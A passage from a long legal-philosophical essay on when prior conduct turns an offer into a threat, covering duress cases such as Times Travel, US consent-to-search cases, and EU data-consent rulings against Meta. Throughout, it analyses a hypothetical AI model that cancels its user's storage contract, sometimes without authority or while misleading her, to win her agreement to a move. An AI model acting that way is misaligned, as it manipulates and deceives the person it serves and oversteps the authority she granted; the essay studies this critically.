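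Bermuda's Court of Appeal held the liquidators to their promise, but the Privy Council set the promise aside. The trial judge had found that Ting opposed the plan solely to deprive the liquidators of funds and so stop the investigation. Saville concluded that Ting had left them no reasonable alternative, and had done so illegitimately, through groundless opposition supported by forgery and false evidence. In return for their promise, Ting offered only to stop doing what he should never have done. Saville doubted whether this was enough to support a contract, but did not need to decide the point.

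When the liquidators signed, they already believed, correctly, that Ting had forged documents and procured false evidence, but their agreement was still not binding. Bad luck had added to the pressure on them, since a court might have disallowed the votes in time if the second judge had not broken her arm. The Privy Council still attributed the liquidators' position to Ting.

### The position without the illegitimate means

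Ting also argued that it was too late to undo the agreement. Undoing a contract normally returns both sides to their earlier positions, and that was no longer possible. In paragraph 39, Saville replied that Ting had created the earlier position by illegitimate means, so the liquidators were not bound by the agreement just because that position could not be restored. Setting the agreement aside instead put the parties where they would have been if Ting had not used those means.

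This is a choice of baseline, and the table shows how much depends on it.

| Situation | Money for the liquidation | Claims against Ting |
|---|---|---|
| The liquidators refuse on 30 December | Almost certainly none | Kept, with no funds to pursue them |
| The liquidators accept | HK$46.6 million | Given up |
| Ting never uses illegitimate means | HK$46.6 million | Kept |

In Borrelli v Ting, whether the settlement was an offer or a threat depends on the baseline. If the baseline is the moment Ting made his demand, the settlement was an offer, because refusing left the liquidators no worse off and accepting brought them money. If the baseline is the position they would have been in had Ting not created the pressure, it was a threat, because refusing cost them money they would otherwise have received. The Privy Council used the second baseline, and the liquidators were able to keep the money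 and also pursue Ting.

In this paragraph, Saville is answering an argument about remedies, not defining a threat. But he had already used the same comparison to explain what was wrong with the agreement, which nobody would have needed without Ting's selfish opposition. The facts do not show whether the right comparison leaves out everything Ting did after the collapse or only his wrongful acts. If he had done nothing, his companies would not have voted and the plan would have gone through.

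In the records example, returning the woman to the moment before she said yes would leave her with storage worth 3. Saville's approach aims to restore the contract worth 10, or to give her its value in money if nobody can restore it. She would have to give up the new service, because without the cancellation she would never have moved. The liquidators kept their money because they would have received it anyway.

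The liquidators also took more than three years to withdraw from the agreement. Ting's lawyers said they should have withdrawn as soon as they were paid, because the pressure ended then. Lord Saville disagreed. The liquidators had done nothing to make Ting think they accepted the agreement, and it was not unfair to wait until they had evidence of large-scale misappropriation. A consent rule that treated every logged approval as final would rule out this kind of later withdrawal.

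### A breach followed by a lawful demand

Ting forged documents, but in another English case, *The Cenk Kaptanoglu* (2012), the party applying the pressure had only broken a contract and then a series of assurances. According to *Compromise and Coercion* (2012), a journal article on the case, a ship's owners agreed on 2 April 2009 to carry a cargo of scrap metal and shortly afterwards handed the ship to someone else. Hodge and Burrows both describe what happened next.

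The owners admitted their mistake, promised to find another ship and said they would compensate the customers, who were selling the scrap to buyers in China. The customers relied on this and did not look for a ship themselves. The substitute the owners found would sail late, and the Chinese buyers would accept the delay only at a lower price. The owners then offered a discount that was far less than the loss. Finally they said they would provide the ship only if the customers gave up all claims over the delay. The customers agreed under protest because the sale was at risk.

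Arbitrators set the waiver aside, and the owners appealed. The owners argued that they had no obligation to provide a second ship, so refusing one was not a threat to break a contract, and that they were only taking advantage of the market. Mr Justice Cooke answered that their earlier breach was "the root cause of the problem". He thought it would be very odd if a threatened breach could amount to duress but a past breach could not, when that breach and the owners' later conduct had left the customers with no realistic choice.

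This is almost exactly the oddity in the records example, where the assistant seems to turn a threat into an offer by cancelling the contract before it speaks. Cooke's decision rules out that move, at least for an agent that breaks an obligation first. It also covers less obvious preparation, since the owners gave assurances that kept the customers from looking for other options until it was too late, rather than removing those options.

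### The airline and the travel agent

The facts of *Times Travel* are closer to ordinary business. Times Travel was a small travel agent in Birmingham that sold almost nothing but tickets to Pakistan on Pakistan International Airlines (PIAC), the only airline then flying direct from the UK. PIAC could end their contract at a month's notice. Several agents said PIAC owed them commission, and some sued.

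On 14 September 2012, PIAC gave all its UK agents notice that their contracts would end on 31 October. Three days later it cut Times Travel's fortnightly allocation from 300 tickets to 60, which would soon have put the agency out of business. PIAC offered a new contract under which the agency would give up its claims for past commission, and refused to let one of the agency's directors take a draft away to get legal advice. Times Travel signed on 24 September.

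The agency later tried to withdraw its waiver so that it could claim the commission. The trial judge agreed that PIAC had owed the commission, and the largest claim was worth about £1.2 million before interest. He also found that PIAC had served the notice and drafted the new terms to make agents lose such claims. Both sides accepted that the pressure had caused the agreement and that the agency had no reasonable alternative. The trial judge let the agency withdraw the waiver, but the Court of Appeal reversed his decision, and in 2021 the Supreme Court unanimously upheld the waiver.

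PIAC differed from Ting and the shipowners because it had a legal right to give notice and cut the tickets. The trial judge also accepted that PIAC genuinely, though wrongly, believed it did not owe most of the commission.

*Times Travel* helps to separate two baselines that *Borrelli* could not. If PIAC had not acted as it did in September 2012, the agency would still have had 300 tickets a fortnight and a contract with no end date. Against that baseline, refusing left it much worse off, so the proposal was a threat. But the agency was legally entitled only to a smaller allocation and a contract that PIAC could end in a few weeks. By that measure, refusing left it no worse off, so the proposal was an offer. The judges did not put it in these terms, but their result fits a baseline of legal rights and not a purely factual one.

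### Two tests for created vulnerability

The five judges reached the same result by two lines of reasoning. Lord Hodge, writing for four of them, began with the few cases in which English courts had found lawful pressure illegitimate, and sorted them into two groups. In the first, someone uses knowledge of a crime, as when a bank in the 1860s got a father to take on his son's debts by hinting that it would otherwise have the son prosecuted for forgery. In the second, made up of *Borrelli* and *The Cenk Kaptanoglu*, a party already exposed to a legal claim uses reprehensible means to manoeuvre the claimant into a weak position and force him to waive the claim. Cutting the tickets was "a hard-nosed exercise of monopoly power", which Hodge did not consider reprehensible.

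Lord Burrows proposed a more exact rule for demands that someone waive a claim. Such a demand is unjustified if:

1. the party making it has deliberately created or increased the other's vulnerability to it; and
2. that party makes the demand in bad faith, meaning that it has no defence to the claim and does not genuinely believe that it has one.

Burrows's first condition resembles Zimmerman's requirement that the person making an offer must have prevented the alternative. Burrows thought PIAC met this condition by cutting the tickets. Only the second condition was not met, because PIAC believed it had a defence. If PIAC had known it owed the commission, Burrows would have let the agency withdraw, but Hodge would not.

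Hodge objected that a powerful company may already demand money for a new contract, even when it knows that nobody owes it the money. He saw no principled reason to treat a demand for a waiver differently. He also thought bad faith would be hard to prove, since companies often go into disputes unsure of their rights. Burrows replied to the first point that bad faith depends on an existing legal right, so a company is bargaining when it demands a high price but dishonest when it makes people give up money it knows it owes them. On proof, he said that the more unreasonable a belief was, the more evidence a court would want that the company had really held it.

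Burrows found "reprehensible" too vague to be a test. Chambers (2021) agrees in *Commercial Negotiations or Illegitimate Pressure*, a dissertation on the case. When Hodge identifies the reprehensible features of the earlier cases, he mentions breach of duty, dishonesty and misleading conduct, but doesn't say which of them matter. Shmilovits, in *Shades of Legality*, calls the court's definition question-begging and would instead ask whether the threat corresponds to the type of transaction. This test would explain why a bank may not use a possible prosecution to get a guarantee. It seems less useful against an agent that removes someone's storage to sell her storage, since the pressure and the transaction are of the same type.

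*Dold v Murphy* (2020), a New Zealand case that both judges discuss, shows how much hard bargaining courts will accept. Murphy owned 6.2% of a tourism company that had received an unexpectedly high offer. He refused to sell unless each of the other two owners paid him an extra AUD 2 million, and they paid. His share was about as large as Ting's and gave him a similar power to block a deal, but he had done nothing to put his partners in a weak position. The court let him keep the money. The comparison is imperfect because his partners could have kept the company, as Burrows noted.

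### The two tests applied to the records example

In the original records example, the woman's claim would probably fail before a court reached either test because, as under Wertheimer's test, she still has a reasonable alternative. In the version where she urgently needs her records for medical treatment, she would meet the requirement of having no reasonable alternative.

In each row of the table below, the other party to the agreement is the company behind the assistant, which will move the records only if she gives up any claims against it. The outcomes are predictions, because neither judge decided a case with these facts.

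| What the company did first | Hodge's test | Burrows's test |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelled her contract knowing that it had no authority, and misled her about it | Set aside | Set aside |
| Cancelled knowing that it had no authority, and told her so | Unclear | Set aside |
| Used a right to cancel, to escape a refund that it knew it owed | Stands | Set aside |
| Used a right to cancel, honestly believing that it owed no refund | Stands | Stands |

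The second row is unclear because Ting and the shipowners both misled people and broke their obligations. If misleading conduct is essential, an agent could pass Hodge's test by being open about what it had done. The last two rows differ only in what the company believed. That distinction would be awkward to apply to an AI system because someone would first have to decide whether the relevant belief was the assistant's or its operators'.

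The table's results also depend on the company asking her to waive her claims. If it asks only to move the records, neither test as worded covers the request, because both concern people who are made to give up a legal claim. She might do better under the older, simpler doctrine. If the company has a legal duty to restore her contract and refuses to do so unless she agrees to the move, it is threatening something unlawful. But if nobody can restore the contract, it is hard to say what the company is threatening. The English tests therefore don't cover the case that began this discussion, though a judge could extend Cooke's reasoning about past breaches to include it.

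### Prior unfair dealing in American law

American law comes closer to addressing this problem directly. The Restatement (Second) of Contracts is a summary of American contract law that judges often follow, though it does not bind them. The first part of its section 176, which Hodge quotes, lists threats that are improper whatever the terms of the resulting deal. They include threats of a crime or tort, of criminal prosecution, and of a breach of the duty of good faith under an existing contract. English law has no such general duty, and Hodge expected American and Canadian courts to be more open to claims like the travel agent's.

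The second part of section 176 covers threats that lead to an exchange on unfair terms. One kind is a threat made significantly more effective by the threatening party's earlier unfair dealing. For example, a supplier might let a regular customer expect the usual price until it is too late to buy elsewhere, and then demand far more. A court applying this rule considers how the earlier conduct contributed to the threat's effect, and that conduct need not have been unlawful.

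This part of the rule still requires unfair terms. It would not cover an assistant that cancelled the contract and then proposed a move at the market price, although the woman would have lost just as much. If the assistant also demanded that she waive her claims, the terms might well be unfair.

### Commercial certainty

These tests have an advantage over principles built from imagined cases because they survived disputes in which each side paid lawyers to find their weak points. But very few decisions support them. Hodge found only two in which a claim of duress by lawful pressure succeeded because one party had manoeuvred the other into a weak position. Courts elsewhere also disagree about the doctrine. The New South Wales Court of Appeal confines duress to unlawful conduct, and the New Brunswick Court of Appeal has criticised the idea of illegitimate pressure as too unclear.

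A court may enforce an agreement without believing that the weaker party freely consented, because judges also want businesses to be able to rely on signed contracts. Hodge quotes a former appeal judge, Jack Beatson, who accepted that this approach leaves "many forms of socially objectionable conduct unchecked". In a 1994 case, a cigarette supplier threatened to stop giving a customer credit unless it paid £17,000 for stolen goods. The customer paid, and later turned out never to have owed the money. The Court of Appeal let the supplier keep it because the supplier had demanded it in good faith, though one of the judges was openly uneasy about the result. The need for reliable contracts matters much less where nobody is trading, as when police ask to search a home.

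The Supreme Court considered duress again in 2023, in a dispute over bonds that Ukraine said it had issued before the war under pressure from Russia. Linklaters' *Ukraine’s defence of duress exerted by Russia to go to trial* explains that the court followed *Times Travel* in asking whether the conduct was bad enough to make the contract unconscionable. The court held that the alleged economic pressure was not, but that the alleged threats of force could go to trial. If Ukraine establishes that Russia threatened force, UKSC Blog's *The Law Debenture Trust Corporation plc v Ukraine* (2023) notes, the trustee for the bondholders must prove that the threats did not contribute to Ukraine's decision. By contrast, a party claiming economic pressure, such as the travel agent in *Times Travel*, must prove causation itself.

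In tolerating economic pressure, courts also assume that the parties are dealing at arm's length. In the cigarette case, Lord Justice Steyn pointed out that the dispute did not involve a consumer or what he called a protected relationship. A separate doctrine, undue influence, applies where one person has gained influence over another and takes unfair advantage of it, typically in a relationship of trust. PIAC and its agents were trading partners with opposing interests. The woman gave her assistant access to her records and contracts so that it could look after them, so the assistant's position is more like a trusted adviser's than an airline's.

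## Decisions on consent to searches and to the use of personal data

Outside contract law, judges and regulators have had to decide whether the asker's earlier conduct invalidates later consent. The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches, and police with no warrant and no emergency generally need the owner's consent to search. In European data law, consent is one of six grounds on which a company may use personal data. Police and companies therefore have reason to arrange circumstances in their favor before they ask.

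### An unlawful detention and a suitcase key

The U.S. Supreme Court's *Florida v. Royer* (1983) describes an encounter at Miami airport in January 1978. Two plainclothes detectives noticed a nervous young man named Royer, who had paid cash for a one-way ticket to New York and checked in two heavy suitcases. They asked for his ticket and driving licence, which carried different names. They told him they suspected him of carrying drugs, kept both documents and asked him to come with them to a small room, which one of them later called a "large storage closet". Without his agreement, one detective then used Royer's baggage stubs to collect his suitcases from the airline.

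The detectives asked to search the luggage only after this. Royer said nothing but produced a key and unlocked one suitcase. When they asked whether he objected to their opening the other, he answered, "no, go ahead". Both contained marijuana. About 15 minutes had passed since the detectives first approached him.

The trial judge found that Royer had consented freely and voluntarily. Five of the nine Supreme Court justices held that his consent was ineffective because the detectives were detaining him illegally when he gave it. The detectives had grounds for suspicion, which the lead opinion accepted as enough for a brief stop. But by the time Royer produced the key, he was effectively under arrest, and they lacked probable cause, the stronger evidence that an arrest requires.

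According to the lead opinion, the same consent would have counted if Royer had given it voluntarily during a lawful stop. Such a stop also puts pressure on a traveller because, as the justices note, an innocent person who agrees to a search on the spot can leave much earlier and is less likely to miss his flight. Someone who agrees for that reason has still consented. The justices therefore compared Royer's position with what the detectives were entitled to do to him, rather than with an undisturbed walk to the gate. This is a moralized baseline in which the law supplies the entitlements.

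The detectives could easily have kept within those limits. In an earlier airport case, *United States v. Mendenhall*, drug agents also took a traveller to a private office, but they had returned her ticket and identification, and they told her that she could refuse a search. The Court accepted her consent. Royer could not practically leave the airport without his luggage, and nobody told him that he could refuse.

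### When the link to the earlier wrong is broken

Consent given after an unlawful act can still be valid. The main test for when the act's influence has ended comes from *Brown v. Illinois* (1975), a U.S. Supreme Court confession case cited in the lead opinion in *Royer*. Chicago detectives investigating a murder broke into Richard Brown's apartment without a warrant or probable cause, searched it, and waited for him. When he came home, they arrested him at gunpoint. At the police station they warned him of his rights, and he made an incriminating statement less than two hours after the arrest and another early the next morning.

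The Illinois Supreme Court let the prosecution use both statements because it thought the warnings had broken the causal link with the arrest. The US Supreme Court reversed that decision. It held that a statement can be voluntary and still be inadmissible, if police got it by exploiting an illegal arrest. Besides any warnings, a judge should consider:

- how much time passed between the arrest and the statement;
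- whether anything significant happened in between; and
- the purpose and flagrancy of the misconduct.

No single factor is decisive, and the prosecution has to show that the evidence is admissible. In Brown's case, little time had passed and nothing significant had intervened. The detectives had arrested him to question him, and did so in a way that seemed calculated to frighten and confuse him.

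The justices compared him with two men in a 1963 case, *Wong Sun v. United States*. Federal agents chased Toy into his bedroom and arrested him without probable cause, and the prosecution could not use the answers he immediately gave them. Wong Sun was also arrested unlawfully, but his confession was admissible. He had appeared before a court, gone home and returned voluntarily several days later to make it.

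Wong Sun might never have confessed if the agents had not arrested him, so a rule that excluded everything the arrest helped to cause would have excluded his confession. The Court rejected that rule in *Brown*. Its decision helps to determine which of the woman's later agreements the assistant's cancellation invalidates. The assistant does not exploit the cancellation when it gets her agreement to correct a misspelled name. Her agreement to the new service's revised terms is more doubtful. The Court treated Brown's second statement as a product of his first, since he had less reason to stay silent once he had confessed. Similarly, a woman who has already moved her records has less reason to refuse new terms.

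The factors need some adjustment here. Fear can fade after a prisoner goes home, but a cancelled contract is still cancelled a year later, so time alone does little to make the woman's answer freer. Restoring the contract would do much more. Justice Powell, who wrote separately in *Brown*, wanted flagrant misconduct to be followed by a similarly clear break, such as a consultation with a lawyer or an appearance before a magistrate. When police had relied in good faith on a warrant that later proved invalid, he would usually have accepted warnings and a voluntary statement as enough. An assistant that honestly misread its permissions might similarly deserve more leniency than one that knew it had no authority to cancel.

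In practice, the officers' purpose seems to matter a great deal. *Fruit of the Poisonous Tree*, a guide from the Alameda County District Attorney's Office in California, advises that evidence is almost always tainted if officers intentionally or recklessly broke the law to obtain it.

*Brown* also bears on whether disclosure can repair consent. The justices feared that if warnings always removed the taint of an illegal arrest, police would have a reason to make such arrests and then read out the warnings. An assistant could use disclosure the same way, cancelling the woman's contract first and explaining afterwards. The warnings also did not tell Brown that he had a right to be released from unlawful custody. An assistant that tells the woman her contract has ended, but not that it owes her a replacement, makes a similar omission.

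Excluding evidence takes away what police gained by breaking the law, which discourages them from doing it again, but it does not compensate the person they wronged. The Court quoted an earlier description of the rule as "calculated to prevent, not to repair". A consent rule that only voided the woman's approval would not compensate her either.

### Urgency that the police brought about

The police's purpose mattered in *Brown* because the arrest was illegal. When the earlier step is lawful, American courts care much less about why the police took it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Kentucky v. King* (2011) is the clearest example, although the police in that case entered a home without asking for consent.

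Officers in Lexington were chasing a suspected drug dealer through an apartment building when they lost sight of him near two doors. He had gone into the apartment on the right, but the officers smelled marijuana behind the door on the left. They banged on it as loudly as they could and shouted that they were the police. They then heard movement, which they took for people destroying evidence, and kicked the door in. Hollis King was inside, and the officers found drugs there. He later received an 11-year sentence.

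Police may enter a home without a warrant to stop someone from destroying evidence, but here the officers' own knocking had apparently caused the emergency. Kentucky's highest court held that police may not rely on an emergency if they created it in bad faith to avoid getting a warrant, or if they could reasonably have foreseen that their actions would create it. It found no bad faith but thought the occupants' reaction was foreseeable.

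The US Supreme Court rejected both tests by eight votes to one. It held that police may rely on the emergency unless they created it by violating the Fourth Amendment or threatening to violate it. Justice Alito, writing for the majority, explained that causation alone cannot be the test because people rarely destroy valuable drugs until they fear discovery, so police nearly always cause such emergencies in some sense. He rejected a motive test because the Court generally judges searches by objective circumstances. He thought a foreseeability test would be unworkable for officers who must decide quickly. If they knew only that a suspect had entered one of 20 apartments and they knocked on a door at random, it would be hard to say how likely the destruction of evidence had to be for the test to apply.

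Alito supported this rule with an example about consent. Officers may ask for consent wherever they are lawfully present, and if a person gives it freely, "it makes no difference" that they approached her hoping to get it.

Justice Ginsburg, dissenting, would have required the urgency to exist when the police arrived, and she noted that nothing showed the occupants were worried about the police before the knock. Her comparison resembles the never-acted baseline. Without the knock, the evidence would have been at little risk, and the officers could have applied for a warrant. Knocking on a door does not violate the Fourth Amendment, so the majority would keep the knock in the history and remove only conduct that did violate it.

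A consent rule modelled on the majority's approach would allow most preparatory actions. Suppose the woman had given her assistant full authority over her contracts. It could cancel a contract worth 10, fully expecting her then to agree to the move, and neither its motive nor its prediction would count against it. Cooke's reasoning in *The Cenk Kaptanoglu* was similarly limited because it depended on an earlier breach.

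There are two reasons to hesitate before applying this approach here. First, Alito stressed that people who hear a knock may ignore it and have only themselves to blame if they destroy evidence instead, but the woman cannot avoid the effect of a cancellation by ignoring it. Second, foreseeability seemed an unfair test for police because they make split-second decisions, while an assistant planning a migration has several days. If the assistant keeps a record of its predictions, foreseeability may even be one of the easier things to check.

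Even if the police prepared the situation lawfully, the prosecution must still prove that the person consented voluntarily when asked. *Royer* notes that merely submitting to a claim of legal authority is not enough. A footnote in *King* suggests that police usually could not rely on an emergency to justify entering without a warrant if they had threatened, with no legal basis, to come in unless someone opened the door.

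### Refusing without detriment

Under European data law, whether consent is valid depends partly on what happens to someone who refuses. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines consent as "freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous". Under its preamble, consent is not freely given if a person cannot refuse or withdraw it "without detriment". Consent is also doubtful if there is a clear imbalance of power, or if a company makes a service conditional on uses of data that the service does not need.

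The leading judgment on these rules is the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Meta Platforms Inc and Others v Bundeskartellamt* (2023). Meta collected data about what Facebook users did on other websites and apps and linked it to their accounts. In 2019 the German competition authority found that users had not validly consented to this. A German court then asked the Court of Justice, among other things, whether people can validly consent to data collection by a company that dominates its market.

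The Court of Justice answered that users can validly consent even when the network is dominant. Dominance is still an important factor, because users may be unable to refuse without detriment. They must be free to refuse particular uses of data that the service does not need, without having to give up the network entirely. The company therefore has to offer them an equivalent alternative without those uses, "if necessary for an appropriate fee". It also has to prove that users consented.

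This test checks whether a user who refuses can still have the service she would get by agreeing, without the unnecessary use of her data. It does not use the past as its baseline, so an official can apply it by looking at the options on the screen, without knowing how the company came to offer them.

### Paying or agreeing to be tracked

European regulators rejected the legal grounds other than consent that Meta had relied on for advertising based on people's behaviour. In November 2023 Meta gave EU users of Facebook and Instagram, which had previously been free, a choice between consenting to personalised advertising and paying a monthly subscription for a version without ads.

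Suppose one of Meta's social networks is worth 10 to a user if it doesn't track her. Full tracking reduces that value by 3, and paying for a subscription reduces it by 5. Agreeing to tracking is worth 7, paying is worth 5, and leaving the network is worth 0, so she agrees. Suppose Meta also offered a free version with less tracking, which reduced the value by only 1. That version would be worth 9, so she would refuse full tracking. Whether the choice between paying and agreeing amounts to a threat depends on the baseline against which we compare the 5 she gets by refusing and paying.

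| Baseline | Value to her | Paying compared with the baseline | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| No access to the network | 0 | 5 better | Offer |
| An equivalent service for an appropriate fee, if 5 is appropriate | 5 | The same | Offer |
| The free service with full tracking, as before | 7 | 2 worse | Threat |
| A free, equivalent service that uses less data | 9 | 4 worse | Threat |

The Court of Justice had already ruled out the baseline in the first row, since users must be able to refuse without giving up the network. Meta's case for the subscription fits the baseline in the second row, and Meta can cite the Court's reference to an appropriate fee. But someone then has to decide what fee is appropriate. If that fee were 2, the baseline would be 8 and the same subscription would be a threat.

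The news report *EU regulators criticise Meta's subscription model, citing binary choice* quotes a 2024 opinion by the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities. The Board concluded that large platforms will usually be unable to obtain valid consent if they offer only a choice between tracking and a fee, and advised them to consider an equivalent alternative without a fee. It did not say that charging is always unlawful, so its position is somewhat less strict than the one in the last row of the table.

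The European Commission reached a similar result under another law, the Digital Markets Act, which imposes special duties on the largest platforms. Kluwer Competition Law Blog's *Freedom, Power and Contestability* (2024) explains that legislators considered banning these companies from accumulating personal data, but thought a ban disproportionate and gave users control instead. SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025) reports that users who refuse to let a platform combine their data must have access to a less personalised but equivalent service. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for failing to offer one, and also found that Meta's model had not let users consent freely. The Commission used the baseline in the last row of the table.

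Critics dispute that last finding. In *A First Take on the European Commission's DMA Decision Against Meta*, Barczentewicz argues that the Court of Justice expressly allowed a paid alternative, and that the Commission probably relied on the Board's contested premise that the two-way choice is inherently coercive. This objection is stronger against the finding about free consent than against the fine as a whole, because the Digital Markets Act separately requires a less personalised alternative, and a subscription without ads was not the service the Commission had in mind.

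None of these grounds depends on Facebook having once been free. A network that had charged from the start would have to offer the same alternative. Yet the free years may well have added to the pressure, since someone who has spent a decade gathering friends and photographs on a network loses more by leaving than a new user does. Courts and regulators can take account of this when they consider the company's dominance, but the legal test doesn't include whether the company used free access to make people dependent.

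Meta had already revised its model in November 2024. According to The Current, it cut the subscription price and added a version with ads that were less personalised. The Commission's 2025 decision did not settle whether these changes were enough. BEUC, a European consumer organisation, complains in its *Analysis of Meta 2026 changes to its consent for ads mechanism* (2026) that the new option appeared late in the sequence of screens, and that the wording encouraged users to disregard the later steps. If few users find an option, it changes few answers, even though it formally improves the outcome of refusing.

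In December 2025 the European Commission announced a further change in *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025), which describes an "effective choice" between sharing all their data for fully personalised ads and sharing less for more limited personalisation. Meta began introducing the new screens in January 2026 and, as heise online's *DMA* reports, kept the paid, ad-free version. Meta (2026) says in its compliance report that it still fundamentally disagrees with the Commission, which had compelled it to change how it presented the choice. The Commission said it would monitor the effects and how many people choose the new option. The change leaves open the dispute over whether users can refuse freely when their only alternative is to pay.

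### The two tests applied to the records example

In the American cases, courts trace the effects of an earlier act up to the request, whereas the European rules concern the request itself and what a person would lose by refusing it. The table, in which the woman says yes in every row, applies both approaches to the assistant by analogy, since neither body of law was written for such a case.

| What happened first | What the assistant asks | Search-law test | Data-law test |
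|---|---|---|---|
| It cancelled her contract without authority | To move her records | Consent fails | No objection |
| It used its authority to cancel, to win a yes | To move her records | Consent stands | No objection |
| The provider closed | To move her records, but only if it may also sell her usage data | Consent stands | Consent fails |
| It cancelled without authority, then restored the contract and told her | To move her records | Consent probably stands | No objection |

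The first row passes the data-law test, which checks for unnecessary conditions, because nobody can move the woman's records without handling them. Selling her usage data would be an unnecessary condition, since the move doesn't require it. One could read "detriment" more broadly to include being left with storage worth 3, but the test would then also block a rescue after a bankruptcy.

The tests also require different evidence. Applying the search-law test requires a reliable record of what the assistant did and what it had authority to do. The data-law test requires only the current options and a judgement about which versions of a service are equivalent, so a program could apply it when consent is requested, even if the earlier logs were missing.

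A consent rule that required an assistant to pass both tests would still allow the case in the second row. The assistant has authority to cancel and attaches no extra condition to its request, but it has destroyed the option the woman preferred in order to change her answer. The rule would exclude this case only if it considered the assistant's purpose, as *King* declined to do for the police, or read her authorisation more narrowly. The narrower reading seems reasonable, since she presumably let the assistant manage her contracts to serve her interests, not to make her easier to persuade.

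## Experiments on how people judge and give consent

Many arguments about consent appeal to what most people would say about a case, for example that a slave who obeys to escape a beating is coerced. Psychologists can check such claims by asking people to read short stories and rate what happened. They can also make real requests and count how many people agree. The ratings show which concept of consent people use, and the counts show how hard it is to refuse. Neither shows whether the agreement is valid, since even a widely shared concept of consent can be mistaken, and a count measures only how many people agreed.

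### Agreement obtained by lies and by threats

Most philosophers hold that a lie about something decisive invalidates consent. Sommers, in *Commonsense Consent* (2020), tested whether American adults agree. In each story, one person will agree to a proposal only if a certain condition is met. The other person knows this and falsely says it is met, and the first person agrees. Participants rated whether the first person had consented, from 0 ("not at all") to 100 ("very much").

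| What the lie was about | Participants | Average consent rating |
|---|---|---|
| Whether a sexual partner was married | 100 | 77 |
| Whether insurance would pay for ankle surgery | 97 | 67 |
| What the police were searching for | 58 | 82 |
| The purpose of a research study | 51 | 73 |
| Whether a house had termites | 48 | 73 |

Participants rated the married man's deceit 85 out of 100 for wrongness, yet most thought the woman had consented. When Sommers gave all five stories to a nationally representative sample, the ratings did not differ significantly between stories.

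These participants might only have meant that the deceived person said yes. To rule this out, Sommers compared a lie with a threat. In one story, a man gets a woman to sleep with him by saying he is unmarried, and in the other, by threatening to reveal an embarrassing secret. A separate group had rated the two acts about equally wrong. Among 111 new participants, the average consent rating was 76 for the lie and 31 for the threat, although the woman agreed in both stories. Participants often wrote that nobody had forced the deceived woman and that she could have declined, while one asked of the blackmailed woman, "what choice did she have?"

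Another experiment tested whether agreement obtained by a lie makes a moral difference. A surgeon fixes a patient's bunion while she is under anaesthetic for a different operation. In one version she has refused the extra procedure because she would have to pay for it. In the other she has agreed because the surgeon falsely told her that her insurance would cover it. The average consent rating was 8 after the refusal and 42 after the lie, and participants thought the surgeon who lied deserved less punishment for operating against her wishes than the one who ignored her refusal. They gave the deceived patient's agreement some moral weight, but 42 is below the middle of the scale, so this result is weaker than Sommers's general conclusion that most people accept consent obtained by deception.

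Sommers explains the pattern by proposing that people think a lie defeats consent if it concerns the essence of what the person agreed to, but not if it concerns a side issue. *Commonsense Consent and Action Representation* (2023) points out that testing this idea requires a measure of essence that does not rely on notions of consent. If Sommers is right, most people might accept the woman's consent to moving her records even if the assistant had hidden its part in the cancellation, because who ended the contract is not part of what the move involves.

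It is harder to predict how people would judge an assistant that left the contract running and lied that it had ended. The lies in the table were about the proposal or the person making it, whereas this one is about what happens if she refuses. It resembles a robbery with a toy gun, since the victim believes she has lost an option. Participants might treat it as a threat, even though the assistant only made a false statement.

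Sommers also wrote a story that resembles a preparatory action. A man buys a woman drinks all evening until she can hardly stand, then asks her back to his room, and she agrees. His request contains no lie or threat. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants rated her consent 3.9 on average, compared with 5.5 for the lie about marriage and 3.2 for the threat to reveal the secret. This suggests that people look beyond the wording of a request. But the participants may have been reacting only to how drunk she was, because no version described a woman who had become equally drunk without his help.

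### The capacity to decide and the use of it

Demaree-Cotton and Sommers (2022), in *Autonomy and the Folk Concept of Valid Consent*, asked what makes people accept consent as valid. In stories about sex, medicine and police entry, participants were less likely to accept consent from someone who lacked the capacity to decide autonomously. They were no less likely to accept it when the person had that capacity but failed to use it. A second study in the paper found the same for specific capacities, even when the person made an irrational decision.

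Demaree-Cotton and Sommers conclude that people judge whether someone's consent can change other people's rights and obligations by whether she has the capacity to decide. They judge how wrong the act is partly by how well she actually decides.

The woman with the records is fully competent and reasons well when she prefers 6 to 3. If capacity were all that mattered, most people would accept her consent. But most participants thought the blackmailed woman in Sommers's story had not consented, even though nothing suggested she lacked capacity. Their comments suggest they were judging her options, and the assistant also changed the first woman's options by cancelling the contract.

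### Moral disapproval and judgements of force

If people ordinarily use a moralized baseline to judge whether someone was forced, changing the moral facts of a case should change their judgement. Young and Phillips (2011) found such an effect in *The paradox of moral focus*, but it did not follow the pattern that a moralized baseline would produce.

In their first experiment, a ship will sink in a storm unless the crew lightens it. The captain orders a sailor to throw either the cargo or the passengers overboard, and the sailor obeys. Some participants rated whether the sailor "was forced" to do it, and others rated whether the captain forced him. They thought the sailor was less forced to throw passengers than to throw cargo. But when he threw the passengers, people asked about the captain reported more force than people asked about the sailor. This is inconsistent, because if the captain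 forced the sailor, the sailor was forced. There was no such gap when he threw the cargo.

The answers about the sailor fit Wertheimer's condition about reasonable alternatives, since disobeying an order to drown people is more reasonable than disobeying an order to dump cargo. But no baseline explains why the answers to the two questions differ, because applying a baseline to an order gives the same result however the question is worded.

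Young and Phillips suspect that people adjust their judgements of force to support blaming whoever they are thinking about. In a later experiment, they rewrote the story about the passengers to follow the sailor instead of the captain, without changing what either man did. The average rating of how much the captain forced the sailor fell from 5.1 to 4.0 on a seven-point scale. People's judgements of force therefore seem to depend on their moral judgements, but people do not consistently compare someone's outcome with what she is entitled to.

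This is a reason to be cautious about asking a panel of ordinary people to settle disputed cases. A panel asked whether the assistant forced the woman might answer differently from one asked whether she was forced. The gap may be smaller in her case than in the story of the passengers, because moving one's own records is not immoral.

### Studies that vary the source of the pressure

Young and Phillips also asked whether the storm had forced the sailor to act. In the cargo version, participants judged that the storm and the captain forced the sailor about equally. In the passenger version, they judged that the captain forced the sailor much more than the storm did. People may therefore distinguish between human and natural pressure only when somebody does something wrong. But the story always included both the storm and the order, and the captain did not cause the storm, so this comparison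 is quite different from the one between the provider's bankruptcy and the assistant's cancellation.

*How Do Philosophers Understand Exploitation?* (Ferguson, 2022), a large study, varied the source of one party's power more directly. Its preregistered design has 31 short stories about making, buying and selling mugs. In some, one party's power comes from an injustice, and others vary background luck. Participants rated how exploitative each story was, from 0 to 100.

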